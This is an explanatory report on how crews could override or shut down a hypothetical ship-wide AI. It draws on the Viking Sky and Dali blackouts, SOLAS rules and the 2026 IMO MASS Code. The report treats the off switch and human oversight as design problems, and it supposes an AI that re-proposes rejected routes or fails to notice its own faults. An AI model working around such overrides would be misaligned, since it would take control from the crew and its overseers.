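# Emergency override and shutdown of an AI that runs a ship

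## What it means to override or shut down a ship's AI

People can withdraw control from an AI that runs a ship by overriding it or shutting it down. Overriding the AI means taking over a function it was controlling, such as steering. Shutting it down means ending its operation altogether. This report is about ship-wide AI, which is software that sets goals and modes for several of a ship's subsystems at once (navigation, propulsion, electrical power, fire protection). It sits above the controllers that run each subsystem. The AI that shipping companies use today is much narrower and mostly helps officers keep a lookout.

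The designer of an off switch for a ship's AI has to decide what the ship will do after the AI shuts down. A ship keeps moving for many ship-lengths after its propellers stop, and wind and current keep pushing it. Its crew also need electricity to steer, pump out water and fight fires.

### The layers of control

The example here is an imaginary cargo ship with the machinery of a real cruise ship, the Viking Sky. Four diesel generators feed two main switchboards, which feed the two electric motors that turn the propellers. The details come from *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's report on how that ship lost all main power in a storm in March 2019.

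The bottom layer consists of the machines and the sensors that measure them, and errors here affect every layer above. On the Viking Sky, the remote readings of lubricating oil levels were so unreliable that the engineers no longer trusted the low-level alarms. A ship-wide AI using the same sensors would have received the same unreliable readings.

Each subsystem has its own controller, one level above the machines. An autopilot holds the heading. A power management system starts and stops generators as demand changes, shares the load between them, and cuts off non-essential circuits when a generator goes offline.

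Protective systems work alongside these controllers and act without approval. Each diesel engine on the Viking Sky had its own. If oil pressure fell, the system raised an alarm, then slowed the engine, and shut it down if the pressure became critically low. A four-second delay kept brief drops in pressure from stopping the engine unnecessarily.

The ship-wide AI is the only layer that the real ship lacked. Suppose it orders the example ship to arrive two hours early because a berth has come free. It sets a higher speed, the motors need more electricity, and the power management system starts another generator and connects it. If no generator is available, the power management system limits the motors, whatever the AI has ordered. The power management system can therefore limit the effect of a bad order when there isn't enough electricity, but it has no information about whether the ship should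 be going faster.

People can take control at more than one of these layers. The Viking Sky's switchboards had generator selector switches with positions for local manual, local automatic and, on some, remote automatic control. An engineer at the example ship's switchboard could turn a generator's switch to local manual and run that generator without the AI.

### What AI does on ships in 2026

Nearly all AI on real ships is used for navigation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* describes a watchkeeping assistant from Orca AI that the shipowner Seaspan expanded from small trials to 100 ships. Seaspan's managers used the assistant's data on arrivals and departures to give their captains feedback. Torsten Pedersen, who ran the rollout, expects no unmanned ships in his lifetime except in trials, and Orca AI's chief executive says the product will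 not replace seafarers.

Some systems also steer the ship. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) reports that Robosys Automation fitted its autonomy software to a 26-metre crew transfer vessel in 2025, and that Anschütz tested automatic collision avoidance on more than 250 scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord. Anschütz reported its own test results. An engineer at ABB, which is developing an electronic lookout, told MarineLink that it would help most in good weather on the open sea, when little is changing. In April 2026, MarineLink described autonomous operation as "still in its infancy".

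Larger vessels have sailed under tight limits. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) note in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* that most autonomous ship projects known in 2023, such as Yara Birkeland and ASKO in Norway, were restricted in where they could operate, mainly to a defined area of fairly sheltered national waters. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023) describe the German project B ZERO, which aims for up to eight hours of navigation without a person on the bridge. This is a research goal, and it covers only navigation.

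Neither trade outlet describes a ship-wide AI, meaning a system that sets goals for power, propulsion and fire protection together and trades one off against another. Rating a whole ship on a single scale of autonomy would also be misleading. Frizell and Weir (2024) argue in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that such a scale is of little use for any vessel that still has people in the loop, because its systems will sit at different levels. In an example from Rødseth and Wennersberg, fire protection may have to work without human help for the whole voyage, while navigation may do so only where the ship can detect a problem early enough for an operator to assist.

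Engine protection, power management and hand steering are therefore already used in emergencies, and accident reports provide a check on how they work. How a ship-wide AI would respond when a captain overrules it depends on its design, and the nearest evidence comes from other machines, such as spacecraft and robotaxis.

### Four acts behind the phrase "kill switch"

People who ask for a kill switch may have any of four acts in mind.

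| Act | On the example ship | What keeps running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overruling one decision | The captain rejects a new route and keeps the old one | The AI, in charge of every function |
| Taking over one function | An officer steers by hand | The AI, in charge of everything except steering |
| Shutting down the AI | The crew end its operation and set the goals themselves | The subsystem controllers and the protective systems |
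| Stopping the ship | An officer brings the ship to rest | Generators and pumps, and possibly the AI |

Overruling a decision changes less than the other interventions do. If someone rejects a route, for example, the AI still has the goal and the data that produced it, so it may produce nearly the same route an hour later.

The 2026 *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, uses "override" to mean taking over a function. The person who takes over is then in manual control, though an autopilot or other ordinary automation may still help. Overriding a single function is difficult because functions on a ship depend on one another. An officer who steers the example ship through a harbour may need the bow thrusters, which on the Viking Sky drew their power directly from the main switchboards. If the AI still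 manages power and has just stopped a generator to save fuel, the officer can steer but can't use the thrusters. Designers have to work out in advance which functions a person must take over together.

Shutting down the AI raises a different problem, because each controller stops receiving orders from above. An autopilot that holds its last heading is safe in mid-ocean, but in a river it runs the ship aground at the next bend. Every function needs a new source of orders before the old one stops, and the people giving those orders have to know what is going on. Frizell and Weir doubt that they will. They describe a person as the "third line of defence", who steps in after both the automation and an automatic recovery system have failed. By then the damage is greater, and the person understands the situation less well than if they had intervened earlier. Frizell and Weir are concerned with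 warships, but their argument doesn't depend on enemy action. It applies most to sudden failures, since a crew who choose when to shut the AI down can at least take over its functions first.

Stopping a ship and shutting down its AI are separate actions. A captain can order a working AI to stop the ship, and a crew can shut down a faulty AI and keep sailing.

### A ship in a narrow channel

Confusing these acts is most dangerous where a ship has little room. Suppose the example ship is 30 metres wide and moves at 8 knots, about 4.1 metres per second, along the middle of a channel 250 metres wide. Each side of the hull is 110 metres from the edge of the channel. The AI orders more speed for no reason the officer on watch can see, and somebody cuts the main power to stop the AI. The ship loses propulsion and steering, as the Viking Sky did.

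If the ship's course is now 5 degrees off the line of the channel, it approaches the edge at 4.1 × sin 5°, or about 0.36 metres per second, and reaches it in roughly five minutes. At 10 degrees, it reaches the edge in about two and a half minutes. The ship would slow down as it drifted, which would allow some more time, but a cross-current could offset that.

The crew of the Viking Sky needed 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running with enough power to make between 1 and 5 knots. NSIA found several reasons for the delay. The automatic blackout recovery needed a standby generator, and none was available because one of the four generators was out of order and the other three had just shut down. The crew had never drilled for that situation. About 1,000 alarms went off in the first ten seconds, and the alarm system did not separate the critical ones from the rest. The ship was off an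 open coast, with far more room than in a channel, and still came within an estimated ship's length of grounding with 1,374 people on board. The first tug and rescue helicopter arrived after the time when it would have run aground.

The comparison with the Viking Sky somewhat overstates how long the officer in the channel would need to restore power. The Viking Sky's engines were short of oil, whereas a crew who cut the power on purpose would have working engines and should recover much faster. They would still have to restore power in less than five minutes, in the dark, with alarms sounding.

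Leaving the AI on looks better here. The officer can order the old speed again or take over propulsion, and the machinery needed for either still has power. Even if the AI were steering for the bank, the right response would be to take over the steering and leave the power on. Cutting the main power makes sense only if the crew have no other way to stop the AI from controlling the propellers and rudder, which is a good reason to give them another way.

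The Viking Sky also shows that stopping a machine to protect it can endanger the ship. Each engine's protective system worked as intended, shutting the engine down to keep it from running without oil, but together the shutdowns nearly wrecked the vessel.

### Stop categories

Factory engineers have a vocabulary for the difference between cutting the power and coming to a controlled halt. The standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, sets out three stop categories, which the motor maker JVL reproduces in one of its manuals:

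- Category 0: immediate removal of power from the actuators, the parts that make the machine move.
- Category 1: a controlled stop with the power on, then removal of power once the machine has stopped.
- Category 2: a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, every joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path until it comes to a standstill.

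Factories use categories 0 and 1 for emergencies. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* offers only those two for the emergency stop, and *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 as a response to danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. This is probably because a robot arm can move again if it still has power. A ship under way, however, keeps moving when it loses power, so category 2 is the closest match. The ship slows down under control, holds position, and keeps its power on for as long as that takes. Category 1 suits a ship that ends up alongside a quay, and category 0 suits single machines on board, such as a winch that has caught somebody's sleeve.

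The three stop categories don't strictly cover shutting down the AI, because they concern power to actuators and the AI's computer is not an actuator. A crew could cut off that computer instantly while the rudder and propellers kept their power, provided someone was already controlling them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes seagoing vessels, but some of its ideas are worth borrowing for ships. An emergency stop has to work "without creating additional risks", and a manufacturer may omit it from a machine where it would not reduce the risk. The remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. Under that last rule, resetting the AI's off switch on the example ship would not put the AI back in charge, and a person would have to do that separately.

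### Fallback states

A ship's designers must choose beforehand what condition it will enter if it can no longer operate within its limits. IMO calls this condition a fallback state. The example ship might hold its position with its thrusters, anchor, or continue slowly along a clear stretch of water.

The definition is better without the word "safe". Road-vehicle engineers use the term "minimal risk condition", but Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that a fallback state only has to avoid intolerable risk and is generally not the state of least risk. They also exclude planned handovers, because a ship is still operating normally when its automation reaches a busy strait and passes control to an officer as intended.

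Which fallback state will work depends on where the ship is and which of its systems still work. The Viking Sky kept drifting after its crew dropped both anchors. The classification societies, which set technical rules for ships, say that anchoring equipment is for temporary mooring in a harbour or sheltered area. It is not designed to stop a drifting ship or to hold one off an exposed coast in rough weather. Thrusters can hold a ship in position offshore, but only while they have power. The example ship therefore needs a list of fallback states, and at every point on the route it must be able to reach at least one of them just after losing an important system.

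### Common-mode failure

Designers usually guard against breakdowns by installing spares, such as a fourth generator on a ship that needs three. Spares help when machines fail independently, but in a common-mode failure one fault disables several machines at once, including the spare.

All three running generators on the Viking Sky shut down because their tanks held too little oil as the ship pitched and rolled. Two Norwegian authorities disagree about whether the fourth generator would have prevented the blackout. The Norwegian Maritime Authority (NMA) argues in its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* that the ship would probably have blacked out anyway, because oil was low in all four tanks. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) says only that this was possible, and insists that the ship should not have sailed without the redundancy the rules required.

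The same fault affected more than one ship. None of the five sister vessels had instructions on how far to fill the oil tanks. Engineers on one of them, the Viking Sea, asked the engine manufacturer in June 2016 but got no clear answer. The management company's shore office knew of the exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident, nearly three years later.

Copies of one AI would have much more in common than five sister ships do. If the example ship carried a second copy as a backup, it would help if a computer broke, but not if the software had an error, because both copies would contain it. Every other ship in the fleet would have the same error. An order that shut down every copy at once would also have a common-mode effect, because all the ships would lose their AI, whether they were in harbour, in mid-ocean or halfway through a narrow channel.

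## Manual control on conventional ships, and the Dali blackout of 2024

Anyone who takes over from a ship-wide AI will have to use the ship's ordinary controls. International rules already cover those controls, because officers have long run engines from the bridge without an engineer at the throttle. The rules are in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which governments first adopted in 1914 after the Titanic sank. The current version dates from 1974 and has been amended many times. Its chapter II-1 covers a ship's structure, machinery and electrical systems.

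### What SOLAS requires

Regulation 31.4 of that chapter comes closest to a rule on overriding an AI. Automatic starting, operating and control systems must generally have a manual override, and a failure in any part of the automatic system must not prevent the override from working. The rule is decades older than any proposal for a ship-wide AI, but software that sets an engine's speed is an automatic control system in the ordinary sense.

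More detailed rules apply when officers control the engine from the bridge:

- The bridge must have an emergency stop for the main engine that is independent of the bridge control system (31.2.3).
- Only one place at a time may control the engine remotely, and an indicator at each place must show which one has control. The crew can transfer control between the bridge and the engine room only from the engine room or its control room (31.2.5).
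- Engineers must be able to control the engine locally even if some part of the remote control system has failed (31.2.6).
- If the remote control system fails, an alarm must sound. The propeller must keep its speed and direction until local control is working, unless the ship's flag state considers this impracticable (31.2.7).
- On ships built since July 2004, automation must warn the officer on watch before it slows or stops the engine, early enough for the officer to assess the situation and intervene. The exception is a fault such as overspeed, where intervening would soon wreck the engine (31.2.10).

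The rule on transferring control gives priority to the people nearest the engine. If a ship-wide AI sent its orders through the bridge control system, an engineer could take control of the engine from it, and the AI could not take control back.

Steering has a similar arrangement. The European Union's *Directive 2009/45/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) defines the steering gear control system as the equipment that carries orders from the bridge to the power units, which move the rudder. Regulation 29 of SOLAS requires controls for the main steering gear both on the bridge and in the steering gear compartment at the stern. A person in that compartment must be able to disconnect the bridge's control system from the steering gear (29.8.2). In emergency steering, a crew member does this and then moves the rudder according to telephone orders. SOLAS Chapter V requires crews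 to practise the procedure at least every three months. Disconnecting the bridge's control system would also disconnect an AI that steered through it, so many ships already have something close to an off switch for AI steering.

People at local controls need orders from someone who can see where the ship is going. The United Kingdom's *Boilers and Machinery* (2020) requires two independent ways of passing orders from the bridge to the place where engineers normally control the main engines. One must be an engine room telegraph that shows orders and responses at both ends.

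Manual controls also need electricity. Under SOLAS regulation 43, a cargo ship's automatically started emergency generator must start and supply power within 45 seconds. Regulation 29.14 sets the same limit for backup power to the steering gear on ships with large rudders. The backup need only move the rudder from 15 degrees on one side to 15 degrees on the other within 60 seconds, with the ship at half its service speed or 7 knots, whichever is greater. A ship that loses main power can therefore comply with SOLAS and still go without steering for 45 seconds, then steer slowly.

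The convention also allows the engine room to be unattended at times. According to the Hong Kong Marine Department, regulation 46.3 requires documentary evidence that a ship is fit to run this way. Regulation 49 extends local control to all machinery essential for safe operation and covers failures of automatic as well as remote systems.

An old US Coast Guard *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular* lists "alternate means of control" and "continuity of vital services" among the general concepts that designers should follow. The container ship Dali had several alternate means of control but lacked a continuous supply of electricity on 26 March 2024, when it lost power and struck Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge.

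### The Dali's last 249 seconds

The times and technical details here come from *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

The Dali was 300 metres long, with one main engine and one propeller. Four diesel generators fed a high-voltage switchboard. One of two transformers lowered the voltage for a second switchboard, which powered the lights, two of the three steering pumps, the fuel pumps and the main engine's cooling pumps. A small emergency generator could supply navigation equipment, emergency lighting and the third steering pump, but not the pumps the main engine needed.

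The ship left its berth at about 00:36 with 21 crew and two pilots. Its two tugs let go once it was steady in the main channel, as was usual in Baltimore. The first blackout came at 01:25:00.

| Seconds after first blackout | What happened | Who or what acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Low-voltage power fails and all three steering pumps stop. The ship is doing 8.9 knots, about 975 metres from the bridge | A breaker opens because of a loose wire |
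| 8 | Main engine shuts down | Engine's protective system |
| 17 | Helmsman tells the senior pilot that he has steering | Helmsman, mistakenly |
| 47 | Ship is swinging to starboard with the wheel hard to port | Helmsman reports it |
| 58 | Low-voltage power returns, and with it two steering pumps | Electrician closes two breakers by hand |
| 70 | Third steering pump gets power | Emergency generator connects automatically |
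| 72 | Order for 20 degrees of port rudder | Senior pilot |
| 122 | Order to drop the port anchor | Senior pilot |
| 124 | Second blackout, at both voltages | Power management system disconnects two failing generators |
| 127 | High-voltage power returns | Power management system connects the standby generator |
| 143 | Order for hard port rudder | Senior pilot |
| 156 | Low-voltage power returns | Electrician closes the other transformer's breakers by hand |
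| 166 | Order for full bow thruster, which has no working pumps | Senior pilot |
| 176 | Generators' fuel pump restarts | Third engineer, by hand |
| 190 | Bow leaves the channel and starts to ground in mud | |
| 239 | Anchor chain runs out | Bosun has released the brake by hand |
| 249 | Ship strikes the bridge pier at 6.4 knots | |

The collapse killed six highway workers on the bridge and seriously injured a seventh. The senior pilot had telephoned his dispatcher 59 seconds before the impact, and police stopped traffic 48 seconds before it.

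The Dali lost all steering for only 58 seconds. During the second blackout, the emergency generator kept one steering pump running at low speed, but propulsion never came back.

### The loose wire

A poorly connected signal wire inside the high-voltage switchboard caused the first blackout. During construction, somebody had pushed a label sleeve too far along the wire's end, which made the end too thick to fit fully into its connector. The wire rested against the connector's spring clamp instead of sitting inside it, but still carried current most of the time.

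That current energised a device that let the transformer's breaker stay closed. When the wire lost contact, the breaker opened, just as if an operator had turned its switch to "open". The power management system therefore detected nothing abnormal and gave no warning. A ship-wide AI that relied on the same signals could also have mistaken the fault for a deliberate act by the crew.

The NTSB has strong evidence for this cause. Investigators left the switchboard in the same configuration, and the ship blacked out again two days later and once more a few days after that. Engineers then found the loose wire, secured it, and deliberately pulled it out, which caused the same blackout without an alarm. The NTSB could not establish whether the wire had slipped out of its clamp before that night or during the voyage.

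The crew had no obvious way to find the fault beforehand. The ship contained thousands of such connectors, and a routine inspection three days earlier had recorded nothing wrong. Thermal cameras might have shown the poor connection as a warm spot. The transformer behind the faulty breaker had been out of use for at least seven months until the electrician switched to it the day before the accident, while restoring power after a blackout in port.

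### An engine that shut down to protect itself

The Dali's main engine was still working when its cooling pumps lost power. The cooling water pressure fell, and the system designed to protect the engine shut it down. This put the ship in danger, as a similar shutdown had on the Viking Sky.

The crew were allowed to override this shutdown by pressing a button on the bridge, which was the station in control, within six seconds of the alarm. If they had, the engine would have continued at 40 per cent of its rated speed, about the "slow ahead" setting it was already using, until it ran out of fuel or the second blackout stopped it. The NTSB considered it unrealistic to expect anyone to find and press the button in time, in the dark, with many other alarms sounding.

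HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which built the ship and engine, told investigators that it had intended the button for false alarms and sensor errors. The engine had the shutdown because the original buyer wanted it to meet the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society that required one. By delivery in 2015, the owner had chosen another society, whose rules did not require it, but the builder kept the shutdown and made it possible to cancel.

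The NTSB found that this arrangement met classification standards when the ship was built. But SOLAS's warning rule is meant to let an officer look at the ship's surroundings before the engine stops, and six seconds seems too short for that. An override on a ship-wide AI would be just as hard to use if the time to use it expired before a busy officer could read the alarm.

### The wrong fuel pump

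Electricity returned after 58 seconds, but the generators were already running out of fuel. They depended on a flushing pump meant for cleaning fuel out of the pipes during maintenance. The pump had no backup and did not restart by itself after a blackout, so somebody had to walk down two decks with a flashlight and start it.

The proper fuel pumps came in pairs and restarted automatically. The crew had not used them for at least seven months because they and their pipes contained old fuel, possibly with bacterial growth, and cleaning them would have taken days. The flushing pump the crew used instead worked adequately as long as the power stayed on.

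On 25 March, while the Dali was in port, a crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake and stalled the only generator in use. The standby generator took over, but it failed after about five minutes for lack of fuel pressure because its flushing pump was not running. The next night, the two generators in use lasted about two minutes after the pump stopped.

Managers ashore could have found out that the Dali's crew was using the flushing pump in place of the proper pumps. Synergy Marine, which operated the ship, received live data from it and spoke with the crew at least daily. Two of the company's inspection reports contained photographs of the flushing pump. An email in January 2024, copied to the ship's technical manager, described the proper pumps as isolated and the flushing pump as permanently in use. The manager later told investigators that he had been unaware of the practice. The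 crew of at least one other Synergy ship also used a flushing pump this way, at least occasionally. A company that supervises a fleet of AI-run ships from shore could collect far more data than Synergy did and still miss an unsafe setting if nobody is assigned to look for it.

### Automatic and manual recovery

The Dali regained power through both automatic and manual steps, and the manual ones took most of the time. After the second blackout, the standby generator connected in three seconds. The electrician took 58 seconds to close the transformer breakers the first time and 32 seconds the second.

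The Dali's crew had to restore power by hand because they had set the transformer breakers to manual mode. In automatic mode, the spare transformer would have connected after about 10 seconds. Neither the operator nor the classification society had a rule on which setting to use. The NTSB concluded that automatic mode would not have prevented either blackout but would have given the crew 48 more seconds with low-voltage power.

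Those seconds mattered for the engine, which the crew had to restart manually. Its cooling pumps were set to wait 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned before starting. By the times in the table, the pumps could have started at about 103 seconds, only 21 seconds before the second blackout would have stopped them again. After the second recovery, they could have started at about 201 seconds, 48 seconds before the impact.

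The NTSB thinks the second blackout would probably not have happened if the crew had used the proper fuel pumps. The cooling pumps could then have run from 103 seconds onwards, or from 55 seconds if the breakers had also been in automatic mode. The crew would have had between two and a half and just over three minutes to restart the engine and use it. That might not have been enough to miss the pier, and the NTSB does not claim that it would have been.

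The emergency generator also started late, taking 70 seconds instead of the permitted 45, probably because a switch did not register that the generator's radiator damper had opened. It started on time in tests after the accident. The NTSB judged that the delay probably made little difference to the outcome, because the ship had no propulsion and was so close to the bridge.

### What the crew could do by hand

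The crew were not slow or incompetent. NTSB found the engineers' response to the first blackout timely, and judged the same of the pilots and officers on the bridge. They tried every means of control they had, and none of them could work in the time available:

- **The rudder** had power for most of the four minutes, but at low speed a rudder needs the propeller to push water past it.
- **The bow thruster** was off, and would have been ineffective above 5 knots. The ship was doing 7.5.
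- **The anchor** could not have slowed or turned the ship enough even if the bosun had released it immediately.
- **The nearest available tug** was 3.5 nautical miles away, a trip of 16 minutes.

The manual controls that SOLAS requires would not have changed this. The crew needed the engine to start, so an independent emergency stop would not have helped. An engineer at the engine's local controls would still have needed cooling water. Someone in the steering gear compartment could have steered from there if the link to the bridge had failed, but not without power to the pumps.

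Even if the 45-second limit had been met, the Dali could have covered some 200 metres in that time at its speed of 8.9 knots (about 4.6 metres per second). That is two-thirds of its own length and about a fifth of the distance to the bridge. A fixed limit in seconds suits the open sea better than a channel with a bridge across it. The time a person needs before acting is a separate problem, and it matters most on ships with nobody on the navigation bridge.

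The Dali is therefore good evidence that a right to manual control can be worthless without power and time. It is weaker evidence about overriding an AI, because no AI was involved and the failure was electrical. Shutting down a faulty AI should leave the power on, unless the crew use a category 0 stop on the whole ship. The Dali's crew also knew at once that something was wrong because the lights went out, a signal they would not get from an AI that steers slightly off course. Yet even in that obvious emergency, the helmsman and the second mate both believed for a time that they had steering when they did not.

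The accident also suggests that more manual control is not always safer. An automatic changeover would have restored low-voltage power about six times as fast as the electrician did. But the engine, the machine the pilots most needed, shut down automatically. On an AI-run ship, the switch that shuts down the AI should leave automatic power recovery running in the layer below the AI. Otherwise, a crew that regained control would also have to restore power by hand.

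### Recommendations and responses

NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Its main recommendations on ship control, all from November 2025, follow the same line of reasoning:

- The US Coast Guard should study ways for large cargo ships with a single engine to keep propulsion and steering in restricted waters (M-25-16).
- Synergy should make sure that its ships with this engine model do not shut it down automatically for low cooling water pressure (M-25-26). It should also require crews to use the proper fuel pumps (M-25-27) and to keep the transformer breakers in automatic mode except when controlling them manually for maintenance (M-25-28).
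- Hyundai should find the other active ships it built with this engine and shutdown setting, and warn their owners (M-25-24).
- ClassNK, the Dali's classification society, should urge its counterparts to review their rules on how emergency generators start (M-25-21).

The NTSB also asked Synergy to use thermal cameras and to warn crews about radiator dampers. It asked Hyundai and the connector's manufacturer to deal with the label problem.

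Some changes came before the final report. Synergy now has its ships switch between transformers twice a year, so that a fault in the idle one is less likely to go unnoticed for long. One of its technical managers told the crews he oversaw to stop using flushing pumps as their only fuel supply, but by November 2025 the company had not made this a written policy. The Maryland pilots' association changed its emergency procedure so that dispatchers call the bridge authority before the Coast Guard.

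Bridge owners have done more, partly because the NTSB sent them urgent recommendations in March 2025. It asked 30 owners of 68 bridges to calculate the risk of collapse from a ship strike. By November it had answers covering every bridge. Thirteen respondents had finished the calculation, and five of those had at least one bridge above the accepted risk threshold. Four of these five owners were planning measures to reduce the risk, and the fifth was already carrying out a rehabilitation project.

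According to NTSB, the Key Bridge was almost 30 times over the threshold, and its owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never made the calculation. CBS News reported that the authority still held the Dali solely at fault for the collapse after reviewing the final report. NTSB agrees that the ship's blackout caused the collision, but it counts the bridge's lack of protection among the causes of the collapse and the deaths.

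## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

The manual controls that SOLAS requires are useful only if somebody is on board to work them. In May 2026, IMO adopted the MASS Code for ships on which software or people ashore do part of the crew's work. The Code followed nearly a decade of negotiations and trials at sea, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. Nearly every provision uses the word "should", and a shipowner must comply only if the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) makes the Code a condition of approval.

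### Ships the Code covers

IMO limited the Code to cargo ships that come under SOLAS. It could cover a container ship like the Dali but not a cruise ship like the Viking Sky. The Code excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships in non-commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply it to cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable.

The Code applies to each function of a ship separately, so it can cover a ship with a full crew. If software navigates and people do everything else, the Code applies to the navigation. Automation brings a ship under the Code only if it adds to or replaces something the crew would otherwise do to control the ship.

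The Code defines "autonomous" equipment as equipment that can decide on control actions without human intervention, under specified conditions. A ship-wide AI that raises the ship's speed and calls for another generator on its own would meet this definition. The Code does not mention artificial intelligence because its drafters wanted rules that would suit any technology.

The Code has general principles that apply to every autonomous ship, and separate chapters on navigation, fire protection, machinery and other functions. A flag state may waive one of these chapters if the ship's design makes it unnecessary.

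### From normal operation to an unsafe state

A ship's designers first describe its operational envelope, which covers where it may sail, in what weather, traffic and radio coverage, and how people and software divide the work. Each autonomous system also has its own narrower limits, called its operational design domain. For example, collision-avoidance software might need a minimum visibility.

Suppose the example ship is approaching a harbour when it switches to a fuel tank contaminated with water. Its envelope for coastal waters requires three working generators, two running and one in reserve.

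| Condition under the Code | On the example ship | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | All four generators work | None |
| Degraded state: a system is outside its own limits, but the ship is still within its envelope | Water in the fuel stops one generator, leaving three | An alert about the lost redundancy. The voyage may continue |
| Fallback state: the ship can't stay within its envelope | A second generator stops. The ship slows down and holds position with its thrusters | The ship notifies its crew and remote operators, and follows a response that its designers defined in advance |
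| Unsafe state: the ship is outside its envelope, is not in a fallback state, and could have an accident if nobody intervenes | The last two generators stop and the ship drifts | An alert, and a contingency plan such as calling tugs |

Holding position was a poor fallback state here because the thrusters depend on the same generators and the same bad fuel. Under IMO's Code, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time, depending on the risk assessment. The example ship could also anchor if the water was shallow enough. Under the Code, software or remote operators should be able to release the anchor in an emergency, which was the bosun's job on the Dali.

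The ship also needs time to reach its fallback state. It might take several minutes to slow from 8 knots and hold position, during which it is outside its envelope but not yet in the fallback state. The delay hardly matters in open water, but in a narrow channel the ship could run aground before it stops, so a careful designer would have it slow down after the first generator failed.

The Dali had no fallback state it could reach in the four minutes it had. A flag state applying the Code to a similar ship could refuse to approve a passage under the bridge unless a tug stayed alongside.

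The effect of a failure depends heavily on where the designers set the envelope's limits. If the example ship's envelope had required only two generators, the second failure would have left it in a degraded state, which the Code counts as normal operation, and it could have continued into the harbour. The flag state's review is the main protection against an envelope that is too generous. The ship's certificate comes with a record of its limits and fallback states, so inspectors can at least see what the flag state approved.

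The code's wording is not always consistent. A passage on system design describes a fallback state as continued operation at reduced performance, which sounds like a degraded state.

A faulty AI is harder to fit into this sequence than a faulty generator. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its limits, but an AI that has misread the situation may find nothing wrong. The Code addresses this problem directly only for the system that monitors a ship's stability, which a person or an independent function should be able to supervise continuously to detect failures. For the navigation system, or an AI in charge of several systems, the Code relies on its general rules about human oversight.

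### Overriding the navigation system

Those general rules are in section 8.7. The people responsible for a ship should be able to understand what its systems are doing, check their decisions, and intervene or override them. They should always be ready to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task", and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation first.

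Section 10.7 applies the same idea to software. Designers should give operators accurate, timely information, let them check the system's performance at any time, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption.

Section 16.5 sets a stricter rule for navigation. People should be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the navigation system.

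Independence rules out some obvious designs, such as an override button on the AI's touchscreen. If the captain of the example ship pressed it, the AI's own software would have to process the command, so the button might do nothing if that software had crashed. A switch beside the wheel that disconnects the AI from the steering gear would still work.

An override from shore is harder to make independent of the AI. The order must travel over a communications link to a device on the ship. If that device is the AI's computer, the override depends on the system it is meant to overrule. The ship needs a separate receiver that can disconnect the AI, although IMO does not state this explicitly.

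The Code sets no limit in seconds on how long an override may take or how long an operator may need to understand a situation. SOLAS is more precise about machinery. For example, it sets a 45-second limit for emergency power. Each flag state will have to decide what "ample time" means, ideally based on measured takeover times.

The rule in section 16.5 is also somewhat weaker than it looks, because it requires only that people can override the system. The words "simple", "independent" and "immediately" appear in an "expected performance", the standard way of meeting the requirement. A flag state may instead accept arrangements that comply with other IMO rules, as long as any parts those rules don't cover meet the expected performance.

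The navigation system should also not use a new voyage plan, or change an existing one, without the master's approval. An AI could propose a rejected route again, but could not start following it without that approval. The Code does not call for approval of each manoeuvre to avoid a collision, which would often take too long.

The Code does not specifically require a way to shut down the AI. The closest rule is that crews should be able to isolate autonomous systems before maintenance and restart them safely afterwards. A ship could therefore meet the Code with an AI that people can override at sea but can switch off only for repairs.

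### Power, ballast and fire protection

Section 16.5 does not cover the other systems that a ship-wide AI would run. The general rules on oversight and software still apply to those systems, and each system has some provisions of its own.

SOLAS already requires a manual override for automatic machinery controls, and the Code's machinery chapter relies on that requirement instead of setting its own. The Code adds that neither software nor a remote operator should be able to start a machine while an authorised person on board is operating or servicing it.

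Relying on SOLAS works less well on a ship without a crew, because nobody is aboard to use the local controls. The flag state can grant an exemption or accept a different arrangement, and should record either one on the ship's SOLAS certificate.

The chapter on fire protection has the most detailed provisions on control. People on board and ashore should be able to turn each active fire protection measure on or off separately and see its status. The ship should give a warning before it releases an extinguishing agent, and people should be able to isolate the system before entering the compartment. But the chapter does not call for these controls to be independent of the AI.

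A fire could also destroy the AI. If a fire breaks out in a compartment directly linked to the control of the ship, the ship should stay under control or enter a fallback state. The example ship should have the AI's computer and the switch that overrides it in different compartments, because one fire could disable both if they were in the same room.

The Code mentions ballast only in a list of a ship's characteristics, such as its draught when carrying ballast. A separate chapter covers a system that monitors stability, warns of problems and suggests corrections. If a ship-wide AI acted on those suggestions by pumping ballast from one side to the other, only the general rules and SOLAS would govern how people could stop it.

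This uneven treatment matters because an officer who takes over navigation may still depend on the AI for power, for instance to run the bow thrusters. Under the Code, autonomous systems that do other jobs should not endanger the safe operation of the autonomous or remote navigation system. Read literally, this covers the navigation software and the remote operator, but not an officer on board who has just taken over from them.

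The risk assessment may reveal the problem, since an assessment of one function should cover its effects on others. Extending section 16.5 to every system that navigation depends on would be simpler.

### The master and the place of control

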